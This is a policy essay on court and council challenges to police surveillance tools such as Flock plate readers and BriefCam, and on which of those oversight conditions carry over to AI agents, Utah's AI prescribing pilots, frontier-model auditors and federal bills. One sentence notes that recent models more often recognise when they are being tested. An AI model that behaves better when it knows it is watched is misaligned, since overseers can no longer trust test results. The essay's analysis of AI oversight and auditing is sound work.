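In late November a federal judge in Alabama, Bill Lewis, rejected that reasoning in another criminal case. Lewis described a plate reading as a "snapshot" of a car at one moment and said the court could not speculate about what Flock might become (Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). The courts disagree partly about how to describe the same kind of data. In Kyle's case, fifty sightings in a month were enough to trace a route from Missouri through Oklahoma towards the California border and back, though they averaged fewer than two a day.

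Other courts have also sided with the police since June. Reason reported that a federal judge in California held in September that police did not need a warrant to search Flock's database, and an Ohio court reached a similar conclusion (Frank, 2026, *Courts Are Undecided As To Whether Police Need Warrants*). On 2 October, a state judge dismissed a lawsuit against San José that relied on California's constitution. The judge followed an earlier state appeal ruling that drivers on public streets cannot expect privacy (Menconi, 2026, *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case*). The city still faces a separate federal case. EFF lawyers for the two nonprofits that lost will appeal, arguing that the judge ignored how location data reveals more as it accumulates (Nishar and Crocker, 2026, *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*).

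Of the seven decisions described here, only Hill's went against the police. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, takes recent federal and state cases as a sign that the cameras are unconstitutional. That may prove right on appeal, but it is too optimistic about the rulings so far.

Under the American test, a challenge is also weakest when a system is new. A city with few cameras can argue that it records only fragments of people's movements, and by the time the records are complete enough to persuade a judge, the network may be hard to remove. A shorter storage period would benefit residents regardless of the outcome in court, but it could also weaken a lawsuit, since a week of readings reveals less than a month of them.

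Even if the residents won completely, the cameras would stay up. Police would need a warrant to search the archive for a car's past movements, but roadside alerts about stolen cars would probably continue. A warrant rule would have stopped the search for Kyle's car, because the deputy had no evidence of a crime. It might not have helped Isaacs, since investigators looking into three deaths could probably have gotten a warrant.

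### Time, remedies and compliance

The cases differ as much in what happened after the ruling as in who won.

| Case | Time in court | Result | Check on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirans | August 2021 to January 2025 | Order to stop using BriefCam | No daily fine; the CNIL received a copy of the judgment |
| Nice | July 2025 to January 2026 | Regulator's advice upheld | The CNIL can inspect |
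| Bridges | 2018 to August 2020 | Declaration that the police had acted unlawfully | None from the court |
| Thompson and Carlo | 2024 to April 2026 | Claim dismissed | None needed |
| Williams | April 2021 to June 2024 | $300,000 and limits on arrests and line-ups | A federal court can enforce the settlement for four years |
| Norfolk | 2024 to January 2026, then an appeal | City won | None needed |
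| Kyle | Part of a criminal case | Evidence excluded | The judge applied the remedy directly |

Lawsuits are slower than council votes. Mountain View's council dropped Flock about a month after the police chief's disclosure, while Moirans used BriefCam for more than five years before a court stopped it. La Quadrature du Net's challenge to video analytics in Marseille first came before a court in 2020 and was still awaiting an appeal ruling in 2024. The Nice case took only six months, partly because challenges to the CNIL's decisions go straight to the highest administrative court.

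The French orders to stop are the strongest remedies, but they rely on towns to obey. The claimants in Moirans had asked for a fine of €1,024 for each day the town delayed, but the judges saw no need for one. A ruling against one town also doesn't reliably deter others. The CNIL stopped a microphone system in Saint-Étienne in 2019, yet Orléans still signed a contract for a similar one. The CNIL has also sometimes been late to notice surveillance systems. La Quadrature du Net says that France's national police forces used BriefCam for years, starting in 2015 and 2017, without declaring it.

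When a court excludes evidence from an unlawful search, the prosecution immediately loses what the police found, so the remedy needs no further enforcement. But exclusion protects only defendants who learn about the search, and it does nothing for the many drivers whom the police look up and never charge. Judges can also admit evidence from an unlawful search if officers reasonably relied on the law at the time.

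Detroit's Williams settlement has the most detailed arrangements for checking compliance, with a review of old cases and a judge who can hear complaints. In Oakland, Secure Justice went back to court a year after settling its first lawsuit, which suggests why both are useful. The court's power to enforce the Williams settlement ends in 2028.

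## What carries over to more capable AI

The Detroit settlement covers one police department and one kind of software. It is a guide to AI in general only if the conditions that helped residents challenge cameras and microphones also hold for more capable systems. No study has tested whether they do, and people who argue about advanced AI rarely mention city cameras, so the comparison is an inference from the American, French and British disputes.

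### What the local challengers relied on

Six conditions recur in the successful challenges. The device was visible, so passers-by could ask about it. A named public body had bought it, and a council could instruct that body. The contract had an end date, so Austin could drop its cameras by declining to extend it. Public records laws covered the buyer, which is how a Pflugerville resident got the search log. People with the right documents could check whether an alert was correct, for example whether a car was stolen. The city could also switch the system off and keep operating without it, as Tempe did.

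Control was weaker where a condition was missing. In New Orleans, for example, Project NOLA provided alerts without a contract, and Detroit already owned its facial recognition software.

None of the six conditions is strictly necessary. Nobody in Moirans could see BriefCam, but a resident found it through records requests, and the French courts ruled against video analytics without asking how often it was wrong. The list may also make local oversight look better than it is, because people only dispute systems they know about. A system that met none of the conditions would probably never have been disputed.

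Three newer kinds of system meet the conditions to different degrees. Some police video software lets an officer type a description instead of choosing from a menu. AI agents take a goal in ordinary language and carry out the steps themselves, such as searching files and sending messages. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models. A few companies develop them, and they power many of the agents. The entries below are inferences from how agencies buy and run such systems.

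| Condition | Video searched in ordinary language | Agents used by public agencies | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible device | The camera is visible, but a new search feature is not | No | Only the data centres |
| Named buyer | Usually | Usually, unless staff use their own accounts | No single buyer |
| Contract that expires | Yes, but the feature may arrive under an old contract | Yes, often within a larger software licence | Only for each customer's own use |
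| Records open to request | Yes, including the typed searches if the system keeps them | The agency's records, but seldom the developer's | Very few, because the developers are private companies |
| Results that people can check against facts | For some searches | For some steps, but seldom for the whole task | Only in narrow tests |
| Ability to switch it off | Yes | Yes, if staff can still do the work | A city can stop only its own use |

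### Searching video with a sentence

Older video analytics could search only for labels the developer had chosen in advance, such as shirt colour. Newer software uses a model trained on a huge set of captioned pictures. The model converts pictures and phrases into strings of numbers, and a picture gets numbers similar to those of a phrase that describes it. When an officer types "white van with a ladder on the roof", the software converts the phrase and returns the frames with the closest numbers. Facial recognition works in much the same way, but compares the templates of two faces.

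Surveillance ordinances require councils to approve specific uses, which is harder when officers can type their own searches instead of choosing from a fixed list of filters. Council members could read every filter on a list before voting, but a typed search can be for anything an officer can describe, including a headscarf or a political slogan on a jacket. A council could still forbid certain kinds of search, and the typed phrase would be good evidence of whether officers obeyed. An auditor would learn much more from "man holding protest sign" than from the word "investigation", which officers can enter as the reason for a license plate search.

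The feature can also reach cameras that a city approved years earlier. Police could then argue, as San Diego police did about Flock Nova, that the feature needs no new approval. A French town could not rely on that argument after the Moirans ruling. American cities could require new approval by adopting the ACLU's wording on software that analyses surveillance data.

Some searches are easy to check. If an officer searches for "white van with a ladder" and 15 of the 20 clips returned show one, the software was right 75% of the time. Finding the vans it missed takes longer, because someone has to watch the footage and mark every one. But if an officer searches for "person acting suspiciously", there is no fact to check the clips against. The software will still return the closest frames it has, and an officer may treat the people in them as suspects. Good results on 50 test phrases are also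 weak evidence of how well the software will handle the next phrase an officer thinks of.

### Agents and open-ended work

Public agencies are adopting general-purpose AI quickly. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) reports that the number of AI uses registered by major US federal agencies more than doubled within a year, with a sharp rise in generative models.

An alert about a stolen car is either right or wrong, but much of what an AI agent produces can't be scored that way. Suppose a city's housing department asks an agent to read 400 complaints and recommend which buildings to inspect first. Two experienced inspectors would probably choose different buildings, and both lists could be reasonable. A reviewer could still recognize a poor list, but would have to decide what counts as an error before calculating the agent's error rate.

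The reviewer could still check some of the steps, such as whether the complaints the agent cited exist. The reviewer could also use a log to check whether the agent opened files it had no permission to read or emailed a landlord without approval. These questions have definite answers, like the question of who searched a plate database.

Most of the councils that dropped Flock were reacting to access logs, and very few to error rates. Logs, the evidence that worked best for local challengers, will probably also be available for AI agents, as long as the agency keeps a log of each action and the public can request it. The log may run to thousands of steps for one task, and the vendor may hold it. An agency that wants to read the log, or let an outsider read it, should include that right in the contract.

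An agent may also be harder to switch off than a camera. Police in Tempe knew how to work without plate readers, but if an agent has handled benefit applications for five years, the staff who used to do the work may have left.

Dedyaev's comparison of 30 American cases suggests another limit. Federal agencies mostly used AI for surveillance, enforcement and regulatory control, while cities tended to use it for everyday services. Dedyaev chose the cases to compare levels of government, so they are not a representative sample. Police cameras are also a large exception to the pattern for cities. But if the pattern holds, many of the most coercive uses of AI are in federal agencies, which city councils have no power to oversee.

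### How many tests would it take?

Roseville's police could find the main fault in their plate readers from a small sample, because misread plates caused most of the alerts they examined. With more capable AI, the most worrying failures are often very rare but seriously damaging, such as an agent deleting a court's records, and ruling them out takes far more tests.

Suppose a system fails each test independently with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So a tester who sees no failures in *n* tests can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

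| Tests with no failures | Failure rate that testers can rule out | Possible failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | up to 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | up to 10 |

Software can run 300,000 tests, but someone has to decide whether each result was a failure. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. A developer can have another AI model judge the results, but then someone has to test that model.

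The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system stays the same. If the developer updates the model, the earlier test results may be less informative about the new version. Recent models more often recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use.

### Does a buyer's power carry over?

Saxena and colleagues see procurement as a way to give the public influence over AI. Most agencies cannot build these systems themselves, so they buy them and can set terms. Amsterdam's procurement strategy requires vendors to meet the city's rules on transparency, data ownership and risk management, and to explain how they will involve residents. A city could set similar terms when buying an AI agent. But the paper is a proposal for a 2025 workshop, and Saxena and colleagues describe Amsterdam's strategy as still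 in testing. They also concede that there is limited evidence that involving residents in design leads to responsible AI.

Dedyaev is more pessimistic about agencies' dependence on vendors, because it leaves agencies knowing less about their own systems and limits independent auditing. The two views are compatible, because an agency that doesn't demand access before signing a contract may have to wait until renewal to get it.

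A buyer's influence also depends on how much the seller needs its business. Cities and police departments are among Flock's main customers, and during the wave of cancellations the company shortened its default storage period and tightened its search rules. A frontier developer sells to businesses and consumers around the world, so losing one city would cost it little. States or national governments would have more influence if they bought together.

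Others could argue that fights over cameras are a poor guide to frontier AI, for two reasons. A developer can update a model remotely, so the version that a council approved may have been replaced a month later. Millions of people also use the same model, so a city that refuses to buy it can still suffer if someone elsewhere uses it for a cyberattack on the city's hospital.

A September 2026 letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), gives some support to this second view. The signatories, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute, want binding federal safety standards. They argue that companies' voluntary openness goes "only as far as tech companies will allow". The letter is about national law, and the signatories draw no lesson from local disputes.

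Remote changes by vendors have already caused trouble with license plate readers, as when Flock overrode Oxnard's sharing settings. A contract could require the vendor to give notice of every update and let the city test it first, but a small customer may not be able to get such terms.

Procurement and disclosure rules will probably still work for an agency's own use of more capable AI. But they have little effect on what a developer builds or how its other customers use it.

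### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has written several of the six conditions into its trials of AI that prescribes medicine. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for one company and one product if the agency that regulates the field consents. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each agreement lasts up to 12 months and can be extended at most twice, by a year each time. The state publishes the agreements and can end them at any time, for any reason.

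Nolla Health's pilot lets an AI system diagnose mild acne in adults and prescribe topical treatments. The system cannot prescribe pills or treat severe cases. Doctors review its prescriptions less closely at each stage, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily, after they go out. Doctors then check a weekly sample until the pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

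The state's own description of the stages is stricter in some ways and looser in others. At first, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. A company can apply to move on only after the doctors have agreed with at least 95% of the AI's decisions and the system has missed no "hard stops" in hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a rule that blocks the AI or hands the patient to a person, for example because the patient is pregnant. In the last stage, doctors check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. A severe adverse event puts the system back under full review immediately.

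Utah's approach resembles Green's proposal that agencies should have to show that an algorithm works with the people who will supervise it. It also lets the state measure open-ended work, such as choosing an acne treatment, without knowing the one correct answer, because the state compares the AI's choice with what doctors would accept. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies must also publish how often the AI and its reviewers disagree, next to how often human reviewers disagree with each other. A 5% disagreement rate for the AI is unremarkable if two doctors also disagree about 5% of patients.

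However, doctors' agreement with the AI can overstate how good the system is, because Green's evidence suggests that a doctor who sees the AI's recommendation first will tend to accept it. A better test would be to ask doctors to write their own prescription before seeing the AI's.

The test-count calculation also applies to Utah's thresholds. An AI can miss a hard stop only with a patient who should trigger one. If 300 cases include 15 such patients and the system catches them all, it could still miss up to about 18% of such patients in wider use. Similarly, if the system makes three serious, unreported errors in a month, a 10% sample has about a 73% chance of missing all three.

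Utah has already tightened one threshold. In its first prescribing pilot, the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Doctronic could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but now needs 250 within each group of medicines. By the same calculation, 250 prescriptions without a serious error would rule out an error rate above about 1.2%. Under the old rule, a group with only 30 of the 250 prescriptions could have moved to lighter review with a true error rate of nearly 10%.

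*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the state's medical board wanted the Doctronic pilot stopped. The Utah Office of AI Policy acknowledges that the board raised concerns and describes the exchange as a feature of the system. The board's position resembles that of Oakland's privacy commission, which can give expert advice but cannot refuse a technology. No elected body votes on each pilot, although the office reports to the legislature every year.

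The legal basis is also uncertain. KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law technically did not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its rules and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own requirements, and questioned whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review.

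Utah's approach would suit an agency that uses an AI agent for a narrow, repeated task, such as checking permit applications. The approach needs many similar cases and experts who can judge them. A frontier model that writes software, gives legal advice and runs experiments has no single pass mark, and its developer does not need Utah's permission to release it.

### Auditors for frontier developers

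On 3 December 2026, leaders of AI companies agreed with the Trump administration's AI task force to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The agreement also sets January dates for control standards and board reviews, but it is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*).

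How much these auditors learn will depend on what they can see. With only the public version of a model, an auditor can do no more than a customer can. The local audits suggest a longer list of needs:

- models that the company uses internally but has not released
- logs of what those models did in real work, as well as in tests
- reports of past incidents, using a definition of "incident" that the company did not write alone
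- the right to choose the tests and publish the results

Each item is an inference from an earlier problem, such as the poor logs in Los Angeles or IPVM's trouble buying Flock cameras to test. An auditor whom a developer hires, pays and can dismiss would be in much the same position as the consultants ShotSpotter's maker paid.

The signatories of the letter that ARI published want audits to be mandatory and independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise argues against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence.

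Government evaluators would not automatically be independent either. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News. The story describes concerns about the centre's independence, and EFF had the same concern about San Francisco's surveillance committee.

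### Federal bills and state laws

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The proposals differ on who would test models and what a company would need before releasing one.

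| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Rule before release | The model must meet government safety standards | The developer needs approval | No binding federal safety standards |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

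The SAFE AI Act would give evaluators the most access, because they could test a model before the company used it internally. It would also let the government set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight. These powers go well beyond those a city has over a vendor. But most would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem.

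The MONITOR Act appears to come closest to a surveillance ordinance, since both require approval before use. An important difference is that a council decides whether its own police may use a product, while the MONITOR Act would have a regulator decide whether anyone may use it.

Earlier proposals would have overridden, or "preempted", state laws. A House draft in June would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It covered laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A Senate draft in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

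The newer bills reverse this. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, wants to leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Preemption could still return before anything passes. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the full House by mid-September (Akul Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

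California, New York and Illinois have the most to lose from preemption. All three have passed frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California carries out its law will matter well beyond the state.

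City rules on police surveillance are probably safer, because the June wording was about how companies develop models, while a surveillance ordinance governs how a public agency uses a product. A broader ban on state and local AI laws could affect both kinds of rules, so cities would need to read its definitions closely.

Cities have one direct power over the infrastructure behind frontier models, because data centres usually need local zoning approval and building permits. Disputes over these approvals share several of the conditions that helped residents challenge cameras. The building is visible, the applicant is identified, and residents can speak before officials decide. A council can refuse a site or limit its noise and water use, but the company can build in another town. Land-use law also generally gives a council no way to require safety tests of the models run there.
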